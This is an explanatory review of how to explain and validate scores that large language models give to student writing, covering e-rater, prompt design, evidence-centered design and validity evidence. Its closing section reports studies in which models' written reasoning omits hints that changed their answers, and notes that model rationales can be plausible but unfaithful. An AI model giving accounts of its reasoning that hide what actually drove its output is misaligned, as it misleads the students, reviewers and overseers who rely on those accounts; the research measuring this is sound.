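# Explaining scores that large language models give to student writing: explainability methods, prompt design and validity evidence

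## Why a score from a language model is hard to explain

Automated scoring uses a computer program to give students' written or spoken answers the scores that trained people would give them. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. Newer systems use large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment. An LLM can score an essay or short answer from written instructions, without training on any scored responses to that question. Explaining such a score means showing what in the response and what in the scorer produced it. A student who appeals a score needs that explanation, as does an agency deciding whether the scores are fit for use.

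### Items, rubrics and raters

A constructed response is an answer that the test taker writes or speaks rather than chooses from a list. The question or writing task is the item. Testing specialists often call it a prompt, but in work on LLMs a prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Raters judge responses against a rubric, which describes what a response must contain to earn each score. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which experts select student work that represents each score point and raters then train to reproduce the experts' judgments. NCES, the statistics agency that runs the main national tests in the United States, also has raters score consistently with earlier years, so that a score of 2 means the same thing each year.

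*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) includes an item that asks students to explain how pandas in China and koalas in Australia are alike, and how both differ from pythons. Suppose raters score the item from 0 to 3 and a student answers in three sentences. Sentence A states that pandas and koalas each eat almost only one plant. Sentence B states that a python eats many kinds of animals. Sentence C is a closing remark with no content. A rater can point to A for the similarity and B for the difference, and has no reason to give credit for C.

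Raters often disagree, so testing programs measure how closely two sets of scores match. The standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalizes large differences more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were in random pairs)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that two raters score 100 responses from 0 to 3, that each rater gives every score 25 times, and that they agree exactly on 80 responses. If their scores were paired at random, the expected mean squared difference would be 2.5. If the raters are one point apart on the other 20 responses, the observed mean squared difference is 0.2 and QWK is 0.92. If they are two points apart, the difference is 0.8 and QWK drops to 0.68, although exact agreement is still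 80%. Lorié and Dadey put typical QWK between two human raters at about 0.7 to 0.8 on the tasks researchers commonly use to compare scoring systems.

### Agreement and validity

Agreement with human raters is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, point to the common finding that a program using only essay length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. Nobody would accept such a program, because the test is not meant to measure length.

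A test's construct is the knowledge, skill or ability it is meant to measure. Scores can misrepresent the construct in two ways. Construct-irrelevant variance is a difference in scores caused by something the test should not measure. It would occur if sentence C raised the panda score merely by making the response longer. Construct underrepresentation is the failure of a score to reflect part of what the test should measure. An example would be a scorer that gave credit for naming the three animals, whether or not the student compared them.

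A validity argument argues from evidence that scores support a stated interpretation and use. For the panda item, the interpretation might be that a 3 means the student can compare animals on a relevant point, and the use might be to report results for a school district. The same scores could work well for that purpose but be too weak a basis for holding one student back a year. Agreement with raters is one of several kinds of evidence that belong in the argument. Another is evidence about the process that turns a response into a score, and explanations are mainly relevant to that process.

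### How e-rater reaches a score

In a feature-based engine the whole process is open to inspection. The second version of e-rater, which Attali and Burstein describe, turns an essay into a short list of numbers with names: grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organization, development, and several measures of vocabulary. To find grammar errors, the program compares pairs of neighboring words and parts of speech with their frequencies in a large body of edited text, and picks out pairs that are much rarer than expected. It then computes

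grammar = log((errors + 1) / words)

The formula adds 1 to the error count because many essays have no errors, which would otherwise distort the distribution. Critics may dislike one side effect, but they can see it in the formula. A 300-word essay with two errors gets the same value as a 100-word essay with none, since 3/300 equals 1/100.

The organization feature measures how far an essay departs from a five-paragraph plan with an introduction, three supported main points, and a conclusion. A fourth main point adds nothing to this measure. The development feature is the average length of those parts. According to ETS's *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?*, the engine's scoring model weights each feature based on how the features relate to human scores in a set of training essays, and scores every new essay by the same formula. In its simplest form the formula is a weighted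 sum, so an analyst can multiply a feature such as grammar or organization by its weight to find how many points it contributed.

Such an explanation is complete, but it can reveal the engine's weaknesses. The features are measurable stand-ins for the qualities that a human reader judges, and ETS itself acknowledges that the engine cannot read. According to ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, the engine suits essay-length tasks that raters score for the quality of the writing, not the correctness of the claims. The panda item meets neither condition.

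### How a prompted scorer reaches a score

A prompted scorer is an LLM that assigns scores by following instructions, without training on scored responses for the item. The user puts the item, the rubric and the student's response into one prompt and asks for a number. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, using many layers of arithmetic and billions of stored numbers called weights. If "2" is the most probable token, the output is usually 2.

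Sentences A, B and C go through this calculation together with every word of the rubric. No step produces a line such as "likeness found" or "contrast with python missing". A user can ask for a rationale, the reasons for the score, but the model produces that text token by token too.

*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) places five approaches to scoring on a continuum from full transparency to none. The table uses the same order.

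| Approach | What produces the score | Link to human ratings | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | A trained rater applies the rubric | The score is itself a human rating | The rater's notes, stated reasons and record of consistency |
| Construct features | A statistical model weighs features that stand for parts of the rubric | The model learns to predict human ratings | Each feature and its weight |
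| General linguistic features | A model weighs keywords, short word sequences and similar patterns | The model learns to predict human ratings | The patterns, which can number in the thousands and seldom match a line of the rubric |
| LLM embeddings | A model works from embeddings, the lists of numbers in which an LLM encodes a text | The model learns to predict human ratings | The numbers, which have no names |
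| Prompted LLM | An LLM generates a score from the rubric and the response | None, unless developers fine-tune the LLM on human ratings | The prompt and the output |

A fine-tuned scorer is a language model whose weights developers have adjusted on responses that people already scored. It belongs near the embeddings row because it is linked to human ratings, but its internal numbers are no easier to interpret.

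Whether human raters belong at the transparent end is debatable, since nobody can inspect a rater's brain either. In *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, Morley and Walland (2025) accept that the mind is in some sense a black box but reject the comparison, because examiners annotate scripts against the mark scheme, answer to a team leader, and work within a system of training and accountability that gives others grounds to trust what they report. This is a good argument for trusting examiners in general, but weaker evidence that a particular examiner's stated reason is the real one. Morley and Walland themselves note that two examiners can reach the same mark for different reasons.

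### Sources of opacity

Several different obstacles tend to go under the single name "black box", and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most basic difficulty is that an LLM has no named features. Its internal numbers do not correspond one by one to the ideas in a rubric. Morley and Walland give the example of photosynthesis, a concept that no single artificial neuron (one of the small units that make up the model) represents. Researchers think that models spread each concept over many neurons because language contains more concepts than a model has neurons. A biology teacher therefore could not learn from a printout of every number in the model's calculation whether the model had detected the point about diet.

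A prompted scorer also has not been fitted to human ratings. For the programs in the three middle rows of the table, Casabianca and colleagues argue that if the ratings are sound and the program predicts them well, the evidence for the ratings also partly supports the program's scores. This argument doesn't extend to a prompted scorer. The prompt contains the rubric's words, but the model's response to a phrase such as "adequate support" has not been adjusted to match what raters mean by it. Developers can compare the scores with human ratings afterwards, which can reveal a mismatch but cannot identify its cause.

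Providers also disclose little about their models. Lorié and Dadey observe that very little technical information exists about how each LLM was developed, including its training data. Providers of commercial models usually keep the weights secret too. Without the training data, an outsider cannot check whether it included the item and its sample answers, or whether its writers resemble the students taking the test. Downloadable weights solve only part of this problem, because the developer may still keep the data private.

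Models also change. Most users reach commercial LLMs through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. Casabianca and colleagues note that providers decide when to retire each version and that customers have no say. An explanation applies to the version that gave the score. If a student appeals after that version is gone, nobody can rescore the response with it or test what would have changed the result. For testing programs that still use an API, Casabianca and colleagues recommend rescoring the same set of responses in each scoring period, which would at least reveal a shift.

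Even an unchanged version may give the same response different scores on different runs. The main control is a setting called temperature. For a token *i* to which the model assigns the raw value *z*, the probability at temperature *T* is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the panda response has a probability of 0.7 for "2" and 0.3 for "3". At temperature 0.5 the figures become about 0.84 and 0.16. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the most probable token, so the score should always be 2.

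Setting a language model's temperature to zero does not guarantee consistent scores. Casabianca and colleagues used that setting for a fine-tuned Llama, one of a family of Meta models with downloadable weights, and for OpenAI's GPT-4, which they also tried on ETS essays. Llama was perfectly consistent and GPT-4 was not, but the researchers don't report how often GPT-4's scores changed or by how much. The two models differed in more than one respect, so the difference in consistency could be due to fine-tuning, hosting or something else. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

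Operational testing allows little variation between runs. Lorié and Dadey require that identical responses always receive identical scores once a system is in use, and they describe scoring models as configured to behave that way. A testing program would have to confirm this by repeated scoring before relying on the setting. Variation also makes scores harder to explain. Suppose that someone deletes sentence C and the score falls from 2 to 1. If the intact response also gets a 1 on every fifth run, the drop is weak evidence that the empty sentence was earning a point.

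### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation has to be both faithful and plausible, and the two are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects what produced the score, and plausibility is how well it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Kim and colleagues make faithfulness their first requirement and describe it in terms of the computation behind the model's prediction.

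Suppose a scorer gives the panda response a 2, with the rationale that the student identifies a shared diet and contrasts it with the python's. A teacher would find this convincing, since sentences A and B do exactly that. Now suppose the same scorer gives a 2 to any three-sentence response that names all three animals, including one that claims pandas hunt pythons. The rationale still describes the student's work accurately, but it is false as an account of the score. The teacher could not discover this by reading the response and rationale carefully, because the evidence lies in how the scorer treats other responses. An explanation may also be faithful but unconvincing, such as a list of the several thousand word-sequence weights that a program uses to score.

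When a language model is asked to explain its score, Morley and Walland expect the likely result to be a believable but inaccurate explanation, because training rewards coherent text, which is not necessarily true. They add that such an explanation could lead people to trust the scorer too much. Researchers disagree about what to do with these rationales. Casabianca and colleagues recommend that subject experts review many of them as part of the validity evidence. Kim and colleagues cite such rationales as a notable example of unfaithful explanation, and hold that they cannot reliably meet the needs of students, test developers or score users. Expert review can show that the stated reasons fit the construct, but showing that they are the reasons for the score takes a further test.

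### What an API allows and what needs the weights

The tests a researcher can run depend on their access to the model. With only an API, they can change the input and record the output. This allows them to submit the same response many times, delete or reword a sentence, alter the rubric, collect rationales, and fit a simpler model that imitates the scores. They can also use LIME and SHAP, two common methods that, as Morley and Walland explain, modify the input and measure how much each word contributes to the mark. Morley and Walland consider the result surface-level because it does not show how the model assessed words in combination.

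Other methods need the model's weights. Some measure how sensitive the score is to each token by working backwards through the model's calculation. Another method, mechanistic interpretability, looks for patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to concepts, and could in principle show whether a scorer responds to the comparison of diets or to length. Morley and Walland warn that this work takes a great deal of computing and expertise and so far gives only a partial picture. Anyone who has the weights can also keep the exact version of the model that gave a score for as long as appeals are possible.

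Privacy rules are another reason for testing programs to run their own models. Lorié and Dadey consider it inappropriate to send student responses to public services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and argue for systems under the scoring agency's control. Programs that do this by running an open model on their own machines also get the access that deeper explainability methods require.

### The 2023 NAEP math scoring challenge

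A federal competition showed how much that access achieves by itself. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) measures the achievement of American students over time. In spring 2023 the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs it, invited teams to predict the human scores for ten open-ended mathematics items, five from grade 4 and five from grade 8. Morris, Holmes and colleagues, who won one of the two grand prizes, report in *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment* (2024) that the teams had 251,370 scored responses for training and 27,930 for the test. The target was a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) within 0.05 of the agreement between two human raters on each item. A secondary award was open to teams that could clearly interpret their models in terms of the construct and analyze the results for different groups of students.

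The competition succeeded on accuracy. Morris and colleagues met the target on nine of the ten items, and the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023) lists only one item that no team could score accurately. According to the same report, only one entry did not use an LLM, and it missed the accuracy threshold on every item.

The explanations fell short. In the organizers' own account, *Math Autoscoring is Finally Here*, Schneider and Whitmer (2023) write of the separate prize, "None of the winning teams satisfactorily addressed the issue." Kim and colleagues make the broader claim that no submission met the criteria for interpretability. The organizers' wording covers only the winners, so the narrower claim is safer.

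The winning teams trained their models on human scores instead of relying on prompts, and NAEP's data rules led them to run the models locally. They therefore had a fitted link to human ratings and full access to the weights, but no readable account of what the model had computed. In the system that Morris and colleagues built, a simple classifier based on word counts filtered out many weak responses for most items and gave them the lowest score. An analyst could read that classifier's weights word by word. Scores for the remaining responses were harder to explain. They came from a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa, which also received the student's answers to other parts of the same item, so the score for one written answer could depend on text outside it. Judges had screened every team's technical report for transparency before they looked at accuracy. The winners passed that screening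 and had documented how they built their scorers, but they still could not satisfactorily explain the scores.

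## Writing prompts that make the model reason from the rubric

A prompted scorer has not been trained on human ratings for the item, so its developers can define the construct only in the prompt. If they request only "a score from 0 to 3 for quality" for the panda item, the model has to use its own definition of quality, which may include spelling or length. A more careful prompt specifies what the score means, what counts as evidence for it and what to ignore, so reviewers can check whether the instructions match the construct.

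### Choices in a scoring prompt

A more detailed rubric does not always improve agreement with raters. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt on nearly 40,000 essays, one with only the trait names and the scale, and the other with the full rubric. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best scorer in the study, the full rubric raised QWK from 0.533 to 0.601 on essays that receive a single overall score. It lowered average QWK from 0.321 to 0.235 on essays with six trait scores, and from 0.414 to 0.394 on essays with three. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other.

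A testing program should be cautious about shortening its prompts on this evidence. If the prompt contains only the word "cohesion", the model supplies its own definition, and nobody can identify the one behind the score. Another option is to keep the full descriptions and score one trait at a time. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) covers nine criteria for graduate-level writing in English as a second language and reports that LLMs tended to agree better with human assessors when they assessed each criterion separately. Even then, the LLMs' scores for the use of connectors were consistently more than a point away from the human scores. Separate scoring also needs more model calls, but it gives reviewers a rationale for each trait.

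Developers can also divide a general description into specific steps. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors and OpenAI's GPT-4o score handwritten exam solutions. They scored the first ten with a rubric that described six skills in general terms, and the next ten with a checklist that gave points for particular steps. Agreement among the instructors alone, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC, where 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.88 to 0.94 overall and from 0.28 to 0.89 for solutions of middling quality. The second increase is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the two rounds used different solutions and the first included only three middling ones.

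Scored examples are another way to show what a rubric means. A zero-shot prompt has none, while a few-shot prompt has one or more. An example can show how raters apply a vague phrase such as "some details", but poorly chosen examples can make the scores worse. When Tang and colleagues added one solution with full marks to the checklist prompt, the ICC for middling solutions fell from between 0.77 and 0.90 to between −0.09 and 0.14, depending on the temperature. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 points, where the best solutions earned 20. GPT-4o's average for that student was between 9 and 13 without the example and between 3 and 6 with it. Another student's score rose well above the instructors' average. Perhaps the example showed what full credit looked like but not partial credit. Ten solutions is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to include an example at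 every score point.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before its final answer. The rationale then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the score, so it can influence the score, though it may not. A rationale written after the score cannot have influenced it. A prompt can also require the model to quote the student's response before judging it. Software can then search the response for the quoted words and catch any that the model invented.

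Developers often ask the model to respond in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields that other software can read. A record might have fields for evidence, rationale and score, in that order. Software can then reject a record with a missing field or a score outside the scale, and reviewers can compare the same field across thousands of responses.

### Evidence-centered design

These choices are easier to defend if they follow from a plan for the test. Evidence-centered design (ECD), which Robert Mislevy and colleagues set out in 2003, treats a score as the conclusion of an argument about the student. Designers work out that argument before they write items or collect responses. The framework has three central models, which are written specifications and have nothing to do with language models:

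- The student model names the knowledge, skills or abilities that the score is about. For the panda item it could have a single entry, the ability to compare animals on a relevant point.
- The task model describes the situation in which students show that ability, including the question, any reading material and the form of the answer.
- The evidence model connects responses to the ability. Its evidence rules state which features of a response justify which score, and its measurement component states how to combine scores into a claim about the student. With only one panda score, there is nothing to combine.

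An evidentiary argument ties the three together. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, describe it in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms. Suppose the claim is that the panda response deserves a 2. The data are sentences A and B, about the animals' diets. The warrant is the rubric line that links such statements to a 2, and the backing is a set of responses showing that raters apply the line this way. A rebuttal would be another explanation for the data, such as the student having copied sentence A from the reading.

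When applied to prompts, the framework involves two separate arguments. The model is supposed to construct an argument about the student each time it scores a response. The designers have to argue for themselves that the prompt produces trustworthy scores, using evidence such as agreement with trained raters. Good evidence for the designers' argument does not show that the model's argument about a particular student is sound.

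### A seven-part scoring prompt

Xiong and colleagues turned the framework into a prompt with seven parts. Their printed example is for a grade 6 item in which students retell a babysitter's story from another character's point of view. Much of the prompt is meant to prevent scoring errors. The model must not give features that the task requires of everyone, such as the change of narrator, more credit than the rubric does. It must check for blank, copied and off-topic responses before it considers the higher scores. It must also consider whether copying, length or language errors could explain the apparent evidence.

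A short version for the panda item could read as follows. The rubric and the example response are invented.

> Part 1. Student model. The score is a claim about how well the student can compare animals on a relevant point. Do not reward or penalize length, spelling, grammar or style.
>
> Part 2. Task model. Students answered this question in their own words: How are pandas in China and koalas in Australia alike, and how do both differ from pythons? (Insert any reading material here.)
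>
> Part 3. Evidence model. Use this rubric.
> 3: States a relevant likeness and a relevant difference, and explicitly connects them.
> 2: States a relevant likeness and a relevant difference, but leaves the reader to connect them.
> 1: States only a relevant likeness or only a relevant difference.
> 0: States neither, or is blank, copied or off topic.
>
> Part 4. Evidentiary argument. First quote the words that state a likeness or a difference. Then match them to one line of the rubric. Before you settle on a score, check whether copying or length makes the response look better than its evidence.
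>
> Part 5. Scored example. Response: "Pandas and koalas both have fur. I would not want to meet a python." Evidence: 'both have fur' states a likeness. The second sentence gives a feeling about pythons and no difference between the animals. Rationale: Only a likeness is present, so 1 fits and 2 does not. Score: 1.
>
> Part 6. Output. Return one JSON object with the fields "evidence", "rationale" and "score", in that order. If a neighboring score is close, explain in the rationale why it fits less well.
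>
> Part 7. Response to score. (Insert the student's response here.)

With this prompt, a sound rationale for the three-sentence response would quote A for the likeness and B for the difference, ignore C, and give a 2 because the student never explicitly contrasts the diets. Drafting the prompt also shows the designers that they need to decide whether an implied contrast deserves full credit, which they might otherwise leave to chance. If experienced raters disagree, the designers should settle the question with them before asking a model to apply the rule. An operational version would also need examples at 0, 2 and 3, preferably real responses whose scores raters agreed on.

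### Testing the framework in three grades

Xiong and colleagues compared six prompts using GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, at temperature 0. The model scored 500 responses from each of grades 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and each grade had one narrative writing item. Three prompts were plain (zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought), and the other three followed ECD. The table gives the QWK between the model's scores and the final human scores, and its last row gives the agreement between two human raters.

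| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, zero-shot | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.639 |
| Plain, chain-of-thought | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Plain, few-shot | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| ECD, zero-shot | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| ECD, chain-of-thought | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.671 |
| ECD, few-shot | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.886 |
| Two human raters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The plain chain-of-thought prompt did worst in every grade. It listed general steps such as evaluating clarity, development, organization and language. With this prompt, the model gave a 2 to about 59% of all responses, while human raters gave a 2 to only 20%. In grade 8, the model gave a 2 to 78 of the 100 responses that humans had scored 4. Xiong and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be less useful when the model lacks a clear standard of evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same steps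 also lowered agreement when the researchers added them to the ECD prompt.

ECD few-shot prompting produced by far the highest agreement. Xiong and colleagues credit the framework with providing principled criteria for selecting examples. But the choice of examples cannot explain the grade 6 gain from 0.700 to 0.814, because both few-shot prompts for that grade contain the same five student responses, one for each score. The plain prompt gives only each response and its score. The ECD prompt adds a description of the evidence and a rationale that connects it to the rubric. The researchers print the full prompts only for grade 6.

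The gain combines the effect of the ECD instructions with that of the annotated examples. In grade 8, the instructions raised QWK by 0.067 when neither prompt had examples, and adding unannotated examples to the plain prompt raised it by 0.071. If these two effects added up, the ECD few-shot prompt would have reached 0.777, but it reached 0.886. The extra 0.109 may come from the annotations, or from the instructions making the examples more useful. The experiment did not include a plain prompt with annotated examples, which would help to separate these possibilities.

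Results for the 100 grade 6 responses with a human score of 0 suggest that the annotations mattered. With the plain zero-shot prompt, the model scored 30 of them correctly. This rose only to 34 with the ECD zero-shot prompt, which included an explicit instruction to check for copying, and to 33 with the plain few-shot prompt, which included a copied response with a score of 0. The ECD few-shot prompt included the instruction, the copied response and an explanation of why copying earned a 0, and the model scored 62 correctly.

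Even the best result fell short of human agreement. The gap was 0.064 in grade 8, slightly more than the 0.05 that the NAEP challenge allowed, and 0.146 in grade 6. The sample may also have inflated the model's results. Xiong and colleagues write that the sample preserved the distribution of scores in the full set of responses, but their detailed results show about 100 responses at each score point, which would be unusually even for student writing. An even spread tends to raise QWK because random pairs of scores then differ more. In a class where most students score 1 or 2, errors of the same size would usually give a lower QWK.

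These numbers may not carry over to other essays. Kucia and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, and on essays with a single overall score it reached a QWK of only 0.299 with the full rubric. Their essays, scale and prompts all differed from those of Xiong and colleagues, so a testing program would have to run the comparison on its own items.

### When written reasoning improves accuracy

Besides asking for general steps, a prompt can elicit reasoning by including worked reasoning in the scored examples. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on three middle school science questions about water runoff. Each worked example quoted the student, referred to the rubric and then gave the score. The study compared these with the same number of examples that had only scores.

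The reasoning raised QWK for the total score from 0.55 to 0.80 on the second question, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.89 on the first and from 0.87 to 0.79 on the third. Results also varied within the second question. Reasoning helped GPT-4 judge whether students had identified what the arrows in a diagram showed, but QWK for whether they had explained the size of the arrows fell from 0.79 to 0.55. In some cases GPT-4 treated the word "because" as proof that a student had reasoned. Human scorers had also found it hardest to agree on the second question, so worked reasoning may be most useful where the rubric leaves room for dispute. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on three questions with at most 54 test responses each.

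CoTAL, short for "Chain-of-Thought Prompting + Active Learning", makes use of such disputes. Cohn, Ashwin and colleagues (2025), in *CoTAL*, describe a procedure that other developers could follow:

1. Two people independently score a random fifth of the responses, discuss their disagreements and repeat the process until their chance-corrected agreement reaches 0.70.
2. They put examples into the prompt with written reasoning, including cases that they had argued over.
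3. They run the prompt on responses that it does not contain and look for the most persistent kind of error.
4. They add one example that corrects that error, and then test the prompt on a separate set of responses.

In one engineering task, the scorers disagreed about whether a student had to name a design constraint to earn 2 points, and they decided that a general understanding was enough. A rubric seldom anticipates every such case, and the procedure puts the scorers' decisions into the prompt, where others can read them. The researchers add only one corrective example because, in their earlier work, adding several made GPT-4 misjudge responses it had previously scored correctly.

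The results of CoTAL do not show how much the reasoning contributed, because the baseline was a zero-shot prompt that asked only for scores. Any gain could also come from the examples, the added guidelines or the corrections. QWK for the total score rose from 0.561 to 0.779 on a task that asked students to find errors in a program, and from 0.930 to 0.968 on a task about rules for rainfall and runoff. On the engineering task, the number of wrong scores fell from four to two, but QWK also fell, from 0.970 to 0.965, because one of the remaining errors was large. Each test used only 32 or 33 responses.

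Some of GPT-4's rationales also contradicted its scores or the rubric. One student wrote that absorption should equal the absorption limit when rainfall equals that limit, which the rubric accepted. GPT-4 quoted the answer, restated the rule that allowed it and then marked it incorrect. In the engineering task, it withheld 2 points from a student for not naming specific constraints, although the scorers had decided this was unnecessary. Requiring a quotation and a reference to the rubric makes such errors easier to find but does not prevent them.

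*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses two model calls to separate collecting evidence from scoring. In the first call, an LLM fills in a JSON record of what the response contains. For one science item, the record includes whether the conclusion is valid and which improvements to the experiment the student proposes. In the second call, an LLM assigns the score using the record, the rubric and the original response. For the panda response, the record would show a likeness, a difference and no explicit connection between them.

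The effect depended on the model and the task:

| Responses | GPT-4o, one call | GPT-4o, AutoSCORE | Llama-3.1-70B, one call | Llama-3.1-70B, AutoSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 | 0.717 | 0.533 | 0.504 |
| Biology | 0.681 | 0.743 | 0.704 | 0.660 |
| English | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.490 |
| Essays | 0.251 | 0.344 | 0.428 | 0.575 |

The figures are QWK values for agreement with human scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results in biology to the simple rubric, which mostly requires counting, and to errors in the record that carry over into the score. Simplicity explains Llama's decline in science less convincingly, because the rubric there has three components. GPT-4o's agreement on the essays also remained poor, and its share of exactly correct scores fell slightly, from 28.0% to 26.9%.

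Even where accuracy does not improve, the record is useful because people can check it line by line. Trained annotators checked the records for a fifth of the science responses. They agreed with the model on whether the conclusion was valid in 89.9% of cases, and on the exact number of improvements to the design in 71.7%. However, the second call still includes the student's full response, so the model could assign the score without using the record. Computing the score from the record alone with a fixed formula would prevent this.

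### Models trained to reason

Many newer models generate reasoning before they answer even if the prompt does not ask for it, and users can often choose how much effort the model spends. More effort brings limited gains in scoring. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports a significant improvement across models as effort increases, but the effect differs between models. GPT-5.4's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.701 without reasoning to 0.760 at low effort and improved little after that. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 0.750 to 0.700 at low effort, then recovered to about 0.74 at higher settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results, and its kappa stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 at every level.

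Studies of other grading tasks also found large differences between models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares LLMs' pass or fail decisions with reference judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 84% of the time at both its default and high settings, though the high setting cost four times as much. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. The comparison of ECD and plain prompts used the same model, but Xiong and colleagues report the temperature and no effort setting. It is therefore unclear how much reasoning the model generated beyond what the prompts requested, or whether the six prompts would rank the same at another setting.

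Extra effort by the grading model can also make its scores more consistent. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which concerns answers written by AI models, more effort brought repeated scores for the same answer closer together without changing the average score. For a model called 5.6 Luna, the standard deviation of repeated scores fell from 0.080 to 0.038 on a scale where full marks are 1. Steadier scores for student writing would make tests that edit a response easier to interpret.

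With these models, listing evidence before the score in a JSON record gives less assurance that the score was based on that evidence. The model may have arrived at a score in its earlier reasoning and then filled in the evidence to match. Some providers show users only a summary of that reasoning or none of it, so a reviewer may be unable to check.

### Rubrics that models state for themselves

Developers can also ask a model what rubric it uses. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write out the analytic rubrics by which they scored responses to science tasks, then compared these with human graders' rubrics. The rubrics differed notably, and the researchers conclude that LLMs often take shortcuts and skip the deeper logical reasoning that human graders expect. Giving the models good analytic rubrics that reflected human grading narrowed the gap and made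 the scores more accurate.

A rubric that a model writes on request, like a rationale, may not be the one it applies, but it can help developers decide what to test. If a model's rubric for the panda item included "mentions all three animals", they could submit responses that do only that.

Xiong and colleagues call each output of their prompt an auditable record of the evidentiary argument, but higher agreement with raters does not show that the requested reasoning produced the scores. Each of the five grade 6 examples is longer than the one at the score point below it, so a model could learn that longer stories deserve higher scores and still write rationales about dialogue and pacing. The ECD prompt contains a warning against rewarding length, but QWK cannot show whether the model followed it, because longer stories often are better. Cohn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that whether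 written reasoning guides a model's decisions, and how far, is still an open question.

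## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the score

A model required to give a rationale will write one whether or not it has any bearing on the score. Suppose a scorer gives the panda response a 2 and explains that the student states a similarity and a difference in diet but does not connect them. A reviewer needs to check separately whether this rationale is true of the response, whether it matches the rubric, and whether it produced the score.

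| Question | Check | For the panda response |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the response? | Search for the quoted words and have a reader confirm any paraphrase | Sentences A and B do describe the diets |
| Does it match the rubric? | Subject experts compare the reasons with the rubric line for that score | The rubric gives a 2 when the reader has to make the connection |
| Did it produce the score? | Change something and score the response again | Without the difference, the score should fall to 1 |

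A rationale can pass one check and fail another. For example, a rationale that credits the student's good spelling may describe the essay accurately, and may even give the real reason for the score, although the rubric ignores spelling. The kind of expert review that Casabianca and colleagues gave GPT-4's reasons for its scores on ETS essays covers only the first two rows of the table.

### Reasoning that leaves out an influence

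Most research on whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer uses multiple-choice questions, because researchers can easily add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts this work and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of models trained to reason before they answer. In the 2025 study, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

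Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints toward a wrong answer. A hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five hints that consisted of added text produced 10,276 switches. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

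These percentages are rough. A second method of judging the same reasoning gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Both studies still found that models often left out something that had changed their answer.

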